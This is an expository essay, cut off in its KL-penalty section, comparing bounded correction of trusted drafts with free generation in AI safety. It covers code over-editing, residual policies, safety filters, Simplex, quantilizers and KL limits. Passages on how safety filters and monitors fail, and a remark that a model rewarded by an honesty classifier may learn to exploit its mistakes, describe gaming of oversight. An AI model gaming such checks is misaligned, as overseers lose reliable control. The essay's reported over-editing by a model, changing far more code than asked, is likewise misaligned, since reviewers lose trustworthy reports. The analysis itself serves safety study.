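# Correcting a Trusted Draft or Generating from Scratch: Evidence on a Design Choice in AI Safety

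## What it means to correct a trusted draft, and what the alternative is

An AI system can improve an existing piece of work by making limited changes to it or by producing the whole thing again. In the first design, the system corrects a trusted draft, which is an action, program, text or image that comes from a source people already rely on, or that such a source has checked. In the second, called free generation, the system has no draft that it must stay close to. Engineers choose between these designs in robotics, programming and image editing. The choice matters for AI safety because people often cannot check everything that a capable system produces, and a small change to work they have already checked seems to leave them less to check.

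A small software bug illustrates the difference between correcting a draft and generating a new one. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took a Python function with a one-line mistake, a boundary that was off by one. Correcting that line is enough to pass all five of the task's tests. Asked to fix the function, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which validate inputs, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. This version passes the same five tests. The researchers gave the same input to 20 frontier models. Among those whose five attempts all passed, each model's median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

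The two repairs do equally well on the five tests, but the 60-line one is riskier to approve because any of its lines might change behavior that the tests never exercise. Zhu and colleagues use the term "over-editing" for changing more of a draft than the task required, even when the result works. Some of the over-edited repairs in their study passed every test but still altered the function's outputs or side effects. Input checks are often worth having, though, and a reviewer who thought the original author careless might reasonably prefer the 60-line repair.

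A patch is a set of changes to an existing program, which a reviewer sees as lines removed and lines added. A patch can be large, and GPT-5.4's rewrite also reaches the reviewer as one. A language model's context is the text it receives before it writes, which here is the instructions and the faulty function. Anything in the context can influence the output, so GPT-5.4's rewrite was not purely free generation, because the model had the draft in its context even though nothing forced it to stay close to it. Experimenters get pure free generation by blind resampling, which means asking the model the original question again without showing it the failed attempt.

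### Four designs, and who corrects whom

In robotics the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that takes the state $s$ of the robot and its surroundings and returns an action, usually a short list of numbers such as how far to move the gripper in each direction. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The learner tries actions, receives rewards $R$, and adjusts the policy to make the expected total as large as possible:

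$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right]$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A learner that starts from nothing acts more or less at random, and if the only reward comes at the end of a long task, it may never reach one to learn from.

A residual policy gets around this by starting from a controller that already works. In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) kept an existing controller $\pi$, the base policy, and trained a neural network $f_\theta$ to adjust each of its actions, so that the robot executes $\pi(s) + f_\theta(s)$. The engineer supplies the draft, and the network changes it at every time step. They set the network's last layer to zero at the start, so the robot first behaves exactly as it did before. Their base policies were hand-designed controllers and controllers that plan by predicting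 the results of their actions. *Res-HIL* (2026) traces how later work moved on to base policies learned from human demonstrations.

How far can the network push the robot away from the draft? In the 2018 formula nothing limits it beyond the robot's own range of action. Silver and colleagues say as much: if the base policy is poor, its outputs are merely "hints" that guide exploration. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, give the form now in use,

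$$a = a_{\text{base}} + \lambda \cdot a_{\text{res}}$$

with the base policy frozen and $\lambda$ typically a small value such as 0.1. If each component of the correction lies between −1 and 1, no component of the executed action can differ from the draft by more than 0.1. So adding a correction and limiting it are separate decisions, and only the second makes the change small.

With a code patch, the draft is a program that a developer wrote, or that a model wrote and someone accepted. A model or another developer proposes a change, and a reviewer accepts or rejects it. A request in the prompt or the reviewer's patience can limit the size of the change. The limit can also be strict. In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026), models could replace only a marked span of a faulty program.

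When an image model edits a picture, it starts from a photograph or drawing that the user supplies. In one common method, the software adds random noise to this source image, and the model then removes the noise while following a text description. A setting called edit strength controls how far the result can depart from the source. The composition survives at low strength, but at full strength the noise leaves almost nothing of the source, so the model is effectively generating an image from scratch.

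A safety filter checks each proposed action and changes or replaces it only when it would break a safety condition. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case from May 2016. A student pilot passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level, and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Such systems take the main controller's desired command and output a safe command as close to it as possible. Some adjust the command, while others, like the one in the F-16, hand control to a backup. The idea may extend to conversation. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes a hypothetical filter that amends a chatbot's reply to specify a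 microwave-safe bowl.

The filter reverses the order of the other three designs. In those, the trusted source produces a draft and the AI changes it. With a filter, the AI drafts freely and the trusted part corrects it, so nobody has to trust the draft. Hobbs and colleagues point out that if the filter is sound, safety holds whatever the main controller is, whether a person or a neural network, so engineers can replace it without repeating the verification. A residual policy does not get this assurance from its base controller. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note in their survey of robot learning that adding a learned correction to a controller does not guarantee stability. To guarantee it, engineers must make explicit assumptions about the machine, bound the correction and then analyze the combination.

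A safety filter is therefore hard to classify, because it is a correction with respect to safety and free generation in everything else.

### Three things "trusted" can mean

The US standards agency NIST defines trust, in one of its definitions, as the confidence one element has that another will behave as expected. It defines something as trustworthy if it is worthy of that trust where critical requirements are at stake. People can therefore trust something that isn't trustworthy. The word "trusted" in "trusted draft" covers at least three different grounds for confidence.

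The strongest basis for trust is a proof. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a filter that uses known equations of motion to predict the system's next state under a proposed action. If that state is inside a certified set, the action goes through. If not, a backup controller acts instead. The backup has been formally verified to keep the system inside the set, so a system that starts inside never leaves. But the proof applies to the equations, and the guarantee no longer holds when a real machine deviates too far from them. Some filters have no proof. The one in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also tests actions and replaces unsafe ones with a fallback, but both the test and the fallback are learned. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter and the system it guards can also fail together if both depend on the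 same corrupted camera stream.

A second ground for trust is long use without failure, and the strength of this evidence can be calculated. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials with no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives an upper bound on $p$ of about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Gao and colleagues calculate that 20 trials without failure still allow a failure rate of 13.9%, and 50 allow 5.8%. Commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at around one in a billion flight hours, and showing that from the record alone would take about three billion hours without failure. The record also covers only the conditions that produced it. Silver and colleagues had a hand-written controller designed to push a high-friction block to a target. On a slipperier block (a friction coefficient of 0.18 instead of 1.0), the same controller pushed the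 block off the table.

The weakest reason to trust a draft is that it comes from a familiar source, and this is probably also the most common reason. The base policies that Ma and colleagues describe learned by imitating demonstrations. People build on these policies because they are capable, but nobody has proved them safe, and Ma and colleagues say that imitation alone cannot meet the demands of reliable deployment. Model-written programs have a similar problem. Jha collected 488 that were wrong, and 212 of them passed every test visible to a user. Any of those 212 could end up in a codebase as a trusted draft.

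The argument for correction is much stronger when the draft comes from a verified controller, the first ground for trust, than when it comes from a policy that merely does well on average, the third. Staying within 0.1 of the verified controller is useful if the verification allows for deviations of that size, whereas staying that close to the other policy mostly preserves its average performance.

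### The case for each design

Correction preserves existing work. An old program contains decisions that no test records, such as an odd rounding rule that a customer depends on, and a small patch leaves nearly all of them alone. Zhu and colleagues add that small patches are quicker to review and less likely to break something outside the existing tests. In robotics, freezing the base policy prevents training from erasing its existing abilities, and learning a correction can succeed on tasks where learning from scratch fails. Filters are easier to verify, because checking that a component keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground is generally simpler than checking everything about how the aircraft flies, and it does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex.

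But a draft can be wrong in its whole approach, and then a small change won't fix it. A draft can also strongly influence what a model writes. In his experiment, Jha cut the suspicious span out of a faulty program and asked the model to fill the gap. In 48.9% of attempts, the model wrote back exactly the text he had removed. Filling the gap produced 0.23 distinct programs per attempt, compared with 0.83 when the model started over from the problem. Showing a model its own failure may even make it perform worse. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), code models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters solved six to seven percentage points fewer problems when they had their failed program in context, with placebo feedback, than when they tried again without it. At 7 billion parameters, trying again without the failed program was no longer clearly better, so the result may not carry over to much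 larger models.

Free generation can also reach better strategies far from the draft. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a residual policy cannot take an action 0.3 away from its base policy's choice, no matter how good that action is or how long the policy trains. Small differences add up over a long task, so the robot may still end up somewhere quite new. But a designer who picks a tight limit is assuming that the best behavior is near the existing one.

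The other argument for free generation is that it often doesn't matter where an output came from. If a proof checker accepts a proof of the right statement, the proof is valid, and nobody needs to compare it with an earlier attempt. Where such a check exists, keeping close to a draft adds little assurance and may have serious drawbacks. Tests are a weaker check, since the 212 wrong programs passed all the visible ones. When nobody can check the finished result thoroughly, the draft may be the only record of what earlier users and reviewers found acceptable.

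### The questions, and what a fair comparison holds equal

The dispute is about controllability, anchoring and reviewability. Controllability is how far the designer can limit in advance what the output may become. Anchoring is a draft's influence on later output, which makes the draft's errors or approach persist. Reviewability is how reliably, and with how much effort, a person can judge whether a change is right. The same system can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a tight limit on edits improves control but probably makes anchoring worse.

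Comparing the two designs fairly is hard because a correction usually starts with advantages that are easy to overlook. One is an engineer's knowledge of the task, which the base policy contains and a learner that starts from scratch lacks. If the learner that starts from scratch does worse, that may show only that this knowledge helps. Silver and colleagues therefore added another learner that used the base policy only as an expert to guide its exploration.

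A fair comparison must also give each method the same number of attempts, because a second try will sometimes succeed by luck, whatever the model has been told about the first. Jha gave each method 16 attempts at the same failed program. One method rewrote the span that the tests implicated, one rewrote a random span of equal length, and one was blind resampling. The random span was a control that separated the benefit of editing the right place from the benefit of making any small edit. On 177 failed programs from three models of 26 to 32 billion parameters, blind resampling solved 40 that the targeted edits did not, and the targeted edits solved 3 that blind resampling did not. The targeted edits did worse even though they had the advantage of test results that no ordinary user would have.

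Counting the resources each method uses can change which one looks better. A targeted edit took about 22 tokens (the word fragments that language models write and providers charge for), and a fresh solution took about 371. Sixteen edits used slightly fewer tokens than one fresh attempt, but they solved 6.8% of the programs, compared with 10.1% for the fresh attempt. The edits did better only when the token budget was too small for one fresh attempt. For robots, the comparison should also count the work of making the draft. Gao and colleagues describe a learned correction that needed at most ten minutes of new data on the robot, but that figure excludes the earlier demonstrations and the setup. The comparison should also include reviewers' time, which token counts don't measure.

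Many robot studies run too few trials to compare policies reliably. When two policies are tested 20 times each, success rates of 60% and 70% may differ by chance alone. Gao and colleagues estimate that telling these rates apart takes about 356 trials per policy.

The choice of drafts can also determine much of the result. Every draft in Jha's study was a model's own failed attempt, which might have been wrong from the first line. Zhu and colleagues planted one or two small errors in each of a set of correct programs, so a small repair could always fix the program. Failed attempts favor starting over, while programs with planted errors favor patching. A developer with a broken program usually doesn't know which kind it is.

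## What limits on a correction can guarantee in control systems

A residual policy takes the action $a_{\text{base}} + \lambda\, a_{\text{res}}$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and corrections between −1 and 1, this action stays within 0.1 of the one its base policy would choose in the same state. But a limit on each action doesn't by itself determine where the robot ends up, which is usually what matters.

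### How small corrections add up

Suppose a cart moves along a straight track, and each action sets how far it moves in one step. The base policy plays back a fixed list of moves, and the correction adds 0.1 units in the same direction every time. After 100 steps, the cart is 10 units from where the base policy alone would have taken it, because nothing in the system pulls it back.

Now give the cart a base policy that measures how far the cart has strayed from its planned path and removes half of that deviation at every step. The deviation $d$ then obeys

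$$d_{t+1} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_t + 0.1.$$

If it starts at zero it never exceeds 0.2, since at 0.2 the halving removes as much as the largest correction adds. In general, if each step multiplies the deviation by a factor $\rho$ below 1, the total never exceeds $\lambda/(1-\rho)$, however long the robot runs. Some systems have a factor above 1. A pole balanced on its end falls faster the further it leans, and if deviations grow by 10% per step, the same corrections add up to more than 13,000 units in 100 steps. (A real pole would have hit the floor long before.)

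So $\lambda$ means little until the designer knows how the machine behaves under its base controller. Even a drift of 0.2 is harmless only if nothing dangerous lies within 0.2 of the path. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, added a learned correction to a fixed safe controller in four simulated tasks: balancing a pole, dosing insulin, flying a quadrotor and steering a four-legged robot. Although the fixed controller was safe, its sum with the correction broke safety limits in all four tasks, with an average of 16 violations on the pole and about 1,259 on the quadrotor. The safe controller usually helped, since a learner without one did worse on three of the tasks, including 2,437 violations on the quadrotor.

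### The smallest change that satisfies a rule

A safety filter instead limits what an action may lead to. If the filter adjusts the main controller's proposal $u_{\text{des}}$ as little as possible, its output is

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the safety rule in the current state.}$$

The *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) formulates the correction as a quadratic program, an optimization problem that a computer can solve at every control step.

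Suppose a vehicle at position $x$ is driving toward a wall at $x = 10$ m, and the filter limits its speed $u$ to $u \le 0.5 \times (10 - x)$. At 8 m, the limit is 1 m/s. If the main controller proposes 3 m/s, the filter sends 1 m/s, the closest permitted speed. A proposal of 0.7 m/s goes through unchanged.

The rule works by limiting how fast the gap $h = 10 - x$ can shrink. The gap shrinks at the vehicle's speed, so the rule amounts to $\dot h \ge -0.5\,h$, where $\dot h$ is the gap's rate of change. A gap that shrinks by no more than half its current size per second can keep shrinking but never reaches zero. Engineers call a function like $h$ a control barrier function. It is positive inside the allowed region and zero at the edge, and some available action always keeps it from falling too fast. Older conditions required $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere, which would forbid the vehicle from approaching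 the wall even from a kilometer away. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) and *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) both motivate the modern condition on the grounds that the older one was stricter than safety requires.

The argument assumes that the filter recomputes the speed continuously. If it updated only every three seconds, a vehicle 2 m from the wall and moving at its permitted 1 m/s would hit the wall before the next update. With this rule, updates can be at most two seconds apart.

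In the wall example, the filter changed the proposed speed by 2, twenty times the largest change a residual policy with $\lambda = 0.1$ could make. A filter leaves most actions unchanged and occasionally replaces one completely, while a bounded residual makes only small changes but can make them at every step and in any direction, including toward the wall.

### Why the guarantee needs a safe set

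The wall rule also assumes that the vehicle can change speed instantly. Suppose instead that it can slow down by at most 1 m/s every second. Stopping from 3 m/s then takes 4.5 m, so a vehicle doing 3 m/s at the 8 m mark is still short of the wall but will hit it whatever the filter does.

A safe set leaves out such states. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) defines it as a set that contains no failures and in which every state has at least one action that leads to another state in the set. For the braking vehicle, the set consists of positions before the wall with speeds of at most $\sqrt{2(10-x)}$, which is 2 m/s at 8 m.

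The guarantee follows by induction. If the vehicle is in the set now, some action keeps it there. The filter ensures that the vehicle takes such an action, so the same argument applies at the next step. If such an action were not always available, the vehicle could reach a state in which no action satisfies the rule and the filter's optimization problem has no solution. The continuity theorem for such filters in *Characterizing Safety* (2019) therefore requires at least one permitted action in every state.

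Safe sets are difficult to write down for complicated machines, but a filter can instead search for an escape plan while the machine is running. The filter of Park and colleagues predicts the state that the proposed action would produce, then samples several hundred possible plans from there. If any plan brings the vehicle safely to a stop, the filter allows the proposed action and stores the plan as a backup. A stopped vehicle can stay stopped, so the stopped states form a small safe set that the engineer knows in advance. The plans must be long enough to reach this set, so they must cover more time than the vehicle needs to stop under full braking.

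### Simplex: a fast controller and a simple one

For filters that hand control to a backup, the standard design is the Simplex architecture, which has an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler verified controller, and a rule for switching between them. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented a system by that name in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, as a way to upgrade software in factories and defense systems while they were running. Engineers usually credit the design to Lui Sha's later article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), which Crenshaw (2008) summarizes in a dissertation that Sha supervised.

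At the time, engineers usually protected a system by running copies of a program on several computers and going with the majority result. Sha and colleagues pointed out that this makes upgrades pointless or dangerous. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old majority outvotes them. If they upgrade a majority and the new program has a bug, the system fails. Simplex lets the new program run the plant while the old one stands by, and the two only have to meet the same basic requirements.

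*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not alter, add or delete any, and then quickly check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The combination is provably correct whatever the fast program is, and Sha notes that even a person sorting by hand could take the fast program's place.

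A motor command often can't be checked this way, because nobody can say whether it is correct. Sha instead checks whether the command would leave the machine in a state from which the simple controller can still recover. If recovery might not be possible, the system rejects the command. Otherwise it accepts the fast controller's command, even though it may not be correct.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, built a version of the Simplex architecture for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. The learned controller drives as long as the robot stays in the region from which the simple controller can recover. Once the simple controller takes over, it keeps control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery time in their analysis, because switching rapidly between two stable controllers can make a system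 unstable. On a simulated track with sharp corners, a learned controller whose training they had deliberately cut short strayed up to 2.753 m from the path on its own and up to 0.936 m within Simplex.

Simplex kept the fully trained controller within the 1 m limit on that track but removed nearly all of the speed gained by learning. The controller averaged 0.730 m/s on its own, when it broke the limit, and 0.492 m/s inside Simplex. The simple controller alone averaged 0.490 m/s. A standard controller with no learning averaged 0.949 m/s on the same track and never strayed more than 0.734 m.

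### Learning behind a perfect filter

Such results have given filters a reputation for holding learning back. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that the loss is not inevitable. They start from a failure set, the states that must never occur, and take the largest safe set that avoids it, which they write as $\Omega^*$. From outside $\Omega^*$, no fixed policy can be certain of avoiding failure. In a state $s$ inside it, the safe actions $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ are those after which every possible next state is still in $\Omega^*$. A perfect filter $\phi$ has two properties:

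$$\phi(s,a) \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every action } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ whenever } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The filter always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that was already safe. It can replace an unsafe action with any safe one, not necessarily the closest.

The theorem covers a learner that trains with this filter between it and its environment. The system never leaves $\Omega^*$, even at the start of training. An algorithm that would converge in an ordinary environment still converges, and the policy it converges to, run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

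The proof depends on a simple observation about the best achievable value $V$, the expected total reward from a state onward. The learner may propose anything, but what reaches the machine is always a safe action, and every safe action can get through. Choosing the best proposal is therefore the same problem as choosing the best safe action:

$$\sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \big\} = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \big\}.$$

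Here $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the next state. In the wall example at 8 m, proposals of 1, 2 and 3 m/s are all corrected to 1 m/s, so a learner searching for the best proposal is in effect searching for the best speed up to 1 m/s. The best values of the two problems satisfy the same equation, which has only one solution, so they are equal.

This result supports free generation more than correction. The learner has no draft to stay near, yet in the long run it does as well as any safe policy can. A residual policy has no such guarantee, because the limit on its corrections may rule out the best safe action.

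The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The largest safe set must exist and contain at least one state, and every training run must start inside it. The machine's behavior and the rewards must not change over time, and the rewards must be bounded. Most importantly, a perfect filter must exist. The theorem also compares the result only with policies whose probability of failure is exactly zero, which excludes a policy that earns far more reward at a one-in-a-billion risk of failure. The guarantee applies only at the end of training and gives no bound on training time.

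Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and circling at speed inside a walled square. Exact methods for computing a perfect filter don't scale beyond about six continuous state variables, and the car's observations had 40 variables in one task and 72 in the other, so they built two approximate filters. The first used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It had fewer violations than two standard learners, but still had some. The second predicted whether the car could still stop after each proposed action, and it had no violations in five training runs per task. Both filters matched or beat the standard learners on reward. Because the car was simulated, the second filter's predictions probably had little of the error they would have on a real car.

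With cruder filters, learning can stall. Cao, Zhao and colleagues, including Sha, trained a pole-balancing cart inside Simplex, with the learner's target set 0.1 or 0.2 m from the point where the backup controller holds the cart. The backup stepped in less and less often for about 20,000 steps, and then the improvement stopped. Their explanation is that many different unsafe proposals lead to the same backup action, so the learner gets little information about which of them were closer to acceptable. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since their switching rule was stricter than a perfect filter and the theorem allows unlimited time, but it limits how much an engineer can expect from the theorem.

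Their remedy is to blend the two actions, with a weight on the backup that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the safety margin shrinks. The blend had no violations in the four simulated tasks, and its average reward on the quadrotor was 741, compared with 17.5 for hard switching.

### Keeping a certified controller stable while it learns

A filter corrects an action after the network outputs it. In *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025) instead correct the network's weights during training. They train a residual policy, which adds the network's output to that of a base controller with a stability proof. The residual starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged base controller.

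The proof uses a Lyapunov function $V$, a number that behaves like energy. (It has nothing to do with the value $V$ above.) It is zero at the resting point $x_e$ and falls at every step by at least some amount $\alpha$ that depends on the distance from $x_e$. The combined controller must keep the machine in the certified region and satisfy

$$V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k) \le -(1-c)\,\alpha(\|x_k - x_e\|), \qquad 0 \le c < 1.$$

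The residual may offset up to a share $c$ of the fall in energy, but the energy must still fall. This directly addresses the drift problem. A fixed $\lambda$ allows the same correction everywhere, whereas this condition allows larger corrections where the base controller has a larger stability margin.

To enforce the condition, the algorithm treats each training update much as a safety filter treats an action. Ordinary training proposes a change $\Delta\theta_{\text{raw}}$ to the weights $\theta$, and the algorithm looks for the closest change that keeps every safety measure $g_i$ at or below zero:

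$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \|\Delta\theta - \Delta\theta_{\text{raw}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(\theta) + \nabla g_i(\theta)^{\top}\Delta\theta + \tfrac{\ell_i}{2}\|\Delta\theta\|^2 \le 0.$$

The constant $\ell_i$ limits how sharply $g_i$ can curve, so the left side is a cautious estimate of $g_i$ after the update. The algorithm can measure $g_i$ by running the controller but cannot compute its gradient, so it estimates the effect of a change from recent trial updates and considers only combinations of those updates. It then runs the updated controller on a set of test scenarios. If any $g_i$ is above zero, it raises $\ell_i$ and tries again. Since training starts from a safe controller and accepts only safe updates, every controller along the way is safe.

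To test this, Cao, Borrelli and Joa trained a network to imitate a deliberately bad expert, whose jerky commands failed to bring a simulated sliding mass to rest from a substantial part of the starting states. The trained controller moved toward the expert's behavior where that was harmless, and still succeeded from every starting state from which the certified controller succeeds.

The theorem requires the energy condition to hold in every state of the region, but the algorithm checks only a finite set of scenarios and relies on estimates of the constants $\ell_i$. The working version is therefore supported by tests rather than by the proof, which covers an idealized version. The method is also conservative. When training pushes in an unsafe direction, the projection can shorten or bend the update but cannot find a new direction that would be both safe and better.

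### When the model or the sensors are wrong

Suppose the floor in the wall example slopes, and the vehicle moves 0.2 m/s faster than the filter commands. If the main controller keeps commanding full speed, the filter now stops the vehicle at 10.4 m, 40 cm past the wall. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, in general, a system under disturbances stays inside a relaxed version of the safe set. A designer who estimates that the error cannot exceed 0.2 m/s can restore safety by writing the rule for a wall at 9.6 m, but the guarantee depends on that estimate being correct.

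The estimate can be wrong even after extensive simulation. Jäger and colleagues ran 1,190,700 simulations of their simple controller and concluded that the robot would stray at most 0.681 m once that controller took over. They later measured 0.936 m, because the simulated paths had not covered sharp corners. The robot stayed within bounds only because the 1 m limit left a margin above the estimate. A control barrier filter with a correct model and a valid safe set lets no violations through, but the one tested by Cao, Zhao and colleagues let them through in all four tasks, with an average of more than 17,000 on the four-legged robot.

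Hazards that the sensors miss are worse, because no margin in the model covers them. The 1995 Simplex report explicitly assumes that the controller can observe the plant's state. If the vehicle's sensors miss a box at 8.5 m, the wall rule still permits driving toward it at 1 m/s. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a rover whose safety monitor discards everything above the rover's height and then works from three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. That was enough for their laboratory's corridors, but a staircase going down would probably register as open space.

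### When the safe set is the wrong size

If the safe set is so large that it includes states from which failure is unavoidable, the filter's guarantee is false. Engineers therefore keep the set small, but the filter can then intervene unnecessarily. In 100 simulated crossings with five vehicles, a learned controller caused collisions in 15 without Park and colleagues' filter and in none with it. The filter intervened in 38 crossings, 23 of which the controller would have completed without a collision.

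Park and colleagues also bound this overcaution. Their filter intervenes only when none of its $N$ sampled plans is safe. With 757 samples, an intervention means that, almost certainly, at most 10% of plans drawn in the same way would have been safe. The filter can therefore still intervene when a safe plan exists, and the bound depends on how it draws plans. In a test with a single robot among obstacles, a filter that sampled plans around one main direction left the robot stuck, while one that sampled several directions at once got it to the goal. Both filters prevented collisions. The safety proofs don't guarantee that a robot will reach its goal, because a robot that never moves is also safe by these definitions.

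### Goals without a safe set

Every guarantee here depends on an explicit boundary, such as $10 - x \ge 0$, and nobody has written one for honesty. A filter for honest speech would need a measurable state that includes what the listener already believes, a way to predict how a given sentence will change those beliefs, and a fallback that is always safe. Refusing to answer doesn't meet the last requirement, because silence can also mislead, as when the seller of a car doesn't mention that its brakes are faulty.

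A classifier could be trained to score replies for honesty. It would resemble the neural filter that Oh and colleagues tested, which reduced violations but didn't eliminate them. It might do worse, because a system rewarded for replies that pass the classifier may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Oh and colleagues mention a related worry, that safety training reportedly weakens the reasoning of language models. Their theorem doesn't address this worry, because it concerns a fixed filter outside the learner and a predefined failure set.

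Some rules for AI systems do have sharp boundaries. An operating system can check whether a program is about to write to a file outside its own folder, and refusing the write is usually a safe fallback. Filters probably suit such rules well. For honesty, a designer can still limit how far a model's behavior departs from trusted behavior, often using a statistical measure called KL divergence. Like $\lambda$, this limit restricts the size of a change but not its direction.

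## What staying close to trusted behaviour can guarantee

A designer who has no safe set for honesty may still know honest people and have records of what they do. The trusted draft is then a probability distribution giving the chance that a trusted person would take each possible action in a given situation. The designer lets the AI system depart from this distribution to do its task better, but limits how far.

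### Picking from the best trusted actions

Suppose a company wants a program to answer customers' complaints, and scores each reply by the sales that follow. A program that always sends the highest-scoring reply may deceive customers, because the score measures only sales. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an alternative called the quantilizer. It takes the replies that a trusted clerk might send, ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random, weighted by how often the clerk would send each. With $q = 1$, the program imitates the clerk. As $q$ approaches zero, it sends the highest-scoring reply that the clerk might ever send.

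The limit on harm follows from how the probabilities change. Let $D(a)$ be the chance that the clerk sends reply $a$, and $Q(a)$ the chance that the quantilizer does. The replies it keeps have a total probability of $q$ under $D$. To make them add up to 1, the quantilizer multiplies each by $1/q$, and every other reply gets zero. So $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$ for every reply, and for any harm $c(a) \ge 0$,

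$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c].$$

If the clerk has a one-in-a-million chance of sending a seriously harmful reply, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a chance of at most one in 10,000. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is and can't detect it. According to MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the proposal, no strategy with the same limit on harm scores higher. If no reply may become more than 100 times as likely as it was from the clerk, the best strategy is to make the top-scoring replies exactly 100 times as likely and never send the rest.

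A rough version is easy to build. The program draws 100 replies from the trusted source and sends the one with the highest score. It can send a harmful reply only if one is among the 100, so it is again at most 100 times as likely as the clerk to send one. Engineers call this best-of-N sampling and use it with language models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that the method goes wrong as N grows because the winning replies become less typical of the model, and a learned score is least reliable on atypical replies. To correct for this, the paper's method subtracts points from replies that look unusual.

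### What the quantilizer's bound leaves open

The risk adds up with use. A chance of one in 10,000 per reply comes to at most one in ten over 1,000 replies, compared with one in 1,000 for the clerk. At 10,000 replies the bound reaches 1 and provides no guarantee.

Even that calculation assumes that each harm comes from a single reply. Suppose a harm needs two particular replies in a row, each of which the clerk would send once in 1,000 times, so that the clerk sends the pair once in a million. A quantilizer that chooses each reply separately can raise the chance of each to one in ten and the chance of the pair to one in 100, which is 10,000 times the clerk's rate. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Ranking whole plans instead of single replies restores the limit of 100 times the clerk's rate, but that limit covers the whole plan. In a plan of 1,000 replies,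 each reply can become only about 0.5% more likely on average, which leaves little room to improve on the clerk.

Finding a suitable trusted distribution is also hard. By the rule of three from the first section, showing that a clerk's rate of serious harm is below one in a million would take about three million replies with no serious harm. Some jobs have no low-risk source to copy, because ordinary actions in them have very good or very bad results. Multiplying such a large risk by $1/q$ gives a useless bound. If the risks of a fund manager's trades are offset by gains that the score doesn't measure, a quantilizer may also keep the risks and drop the gains. Carey (2019) proved in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that only exact imitation has any guarantee when the effects the score leaves out can be arbitrarily good or bad.

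Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel without falling. In all three tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the score and did worse on the real aim than the quantilizers, and it did badly overall. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ was clearly better than plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task to which the theory's guarantee applied. One reason may be a lack of examples, since the best 1% of 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

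### The KL penalty

Language-model developers usually limit the average departure from the starting model instead. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy $\pi$ from a starting policy $\pi_0$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are identical and infinite if $\pi$ ever does something that $\pi_0$ never would. It is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ makes everything it does 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted source, so its divergence from that source is $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats.

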